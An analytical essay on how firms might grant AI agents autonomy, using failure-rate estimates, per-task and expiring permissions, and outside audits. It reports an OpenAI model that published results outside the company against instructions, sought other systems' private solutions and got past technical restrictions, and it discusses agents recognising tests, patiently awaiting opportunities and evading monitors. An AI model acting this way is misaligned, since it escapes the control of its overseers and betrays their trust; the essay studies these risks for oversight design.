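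During this period the model took actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. In one case it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. It got past technical restrictions both times. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. This is a problem for any firm whose staff approve an agent's actions one at a time.

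OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

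The model's success in mathematics was evidence of its competence, but the incidents concerned whether it stayed within its limits, so OpenAI was right not to let the success offset them. OpenAI was also sensible to restore only part of the model's access, and to make that depend on specific changes rather than on a waiting period.

But the published evidence for the restoration is thin. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model completed in those weeks, so outsiders can't calculate even a 3/n limit. The replays came from the incidents that had prompted the new safeguards, so they are an easier test than new situations would be. OpenAI also judged for itself which failures were minor.

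The Beta model can roughly estimate how much a failure should set an agent back. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example fails on its 500th task, just after the company has stopped reviewing its commands. The expected failure rate doubles from about 0.2% to 0.4%, and the company should review the next 499 tasks before it stops again, provided they are all clean. But if the developer has fixed the fault, the failure is weaker evidence about the current agent, and the 499 successes before it may be too. The calculation would also be too lenient after a false log entry.

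### Permission for each task

The firm could grant permission separately for each type of task and size of payment. Suppose 280 of the invoice agent's 300 clean payments were domestic and 20 were foreign. The upper limits on its failure rates are about 1.1% for domestic payments and 14% for foreign ones. The firm might let it make small domestic payments on its own while Ruth continues to approve the rest.

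The more finely the firm divides the work, the less evidence it has about each part. If suppliers change their bank details twice a month, the agent would need almost 21 years to handle 499 changes. But Ruth needs very little time to approve two changes a month, so the firm can keep requiring her approval, as it often can for the tasks that take longest to build a record.

Limits of this kind protect the firm even against a patient agent, because they restrict what it can do whatever its motives. They are less effective against harm from a combination of permitted actions, as in OpenAI's case. The firm would also need a limit on total payments, or someone to review a whole week's work together.

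### Permission that expires

Permissions could also expire whenever the developer updates the model, so that each new version has to build its own record. This is the safest response to an update, but it can be impractical. At 300 payments a month, 499 clean payments take about 50 days. If the developer released a new version every month, the agent would never finish its probation, and the firm would either review every payment indefinitely or stop enforcing the rule.

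A compromise is to discount the old record instead of discarding it. Failures should be discounted less than successes, at least until the new version has passed tests on the same kind of task. Otherwise an update would erase a bad record, just as taking a new name does in a reputation system.

The firm could speed up the new version's probation by giving it 300 old invoices whose correct outcomes are known. This would produce results in an afternoon and risk no money, but the agent might recognise it as a test. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations. The firm could instead let the new version propose payments for this month's invoices while the old version, under its existing limits, still makes them. The invoices would then be real, but the new version would have to not know that its proposals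 had no effect.

A fixed expiry date weakens the incentive Kreps and Wilson describe, because an agent that knows its access ends on Friday has less reason to protect its reputation on Thursday. The firm could reduce this risk by keeping its limits on large payments until access ends, however good the agent's record.

### Outside audits

Neither task limits nor expiry helps a firm that has too little evidence of its own, but an outside auditor could pool records from many firms. If 167 firms each used the same version of an agent for 300 payments a month, they would together record over 50,000 payments in that month, about as many as the invented example requires when a failure would cost $100,000. The auditor would have to check that the firms give the agent similar work and report its failures honestly. Pooling would not help against a patient agent, because all its copies might wait for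 the same kind of opportunity.

An auditor could also test for behaviour that customers can't examine, but this depends on the developer's cooperation. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, even though technology companies have called for independent assessment. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading the developer's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

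METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that an outside test can fall well short of an audit. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review and could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A firm that wanted to rely on an outside audit when setting the invoice agent's limits would need to know that the auditor could publish an unfavourable result.
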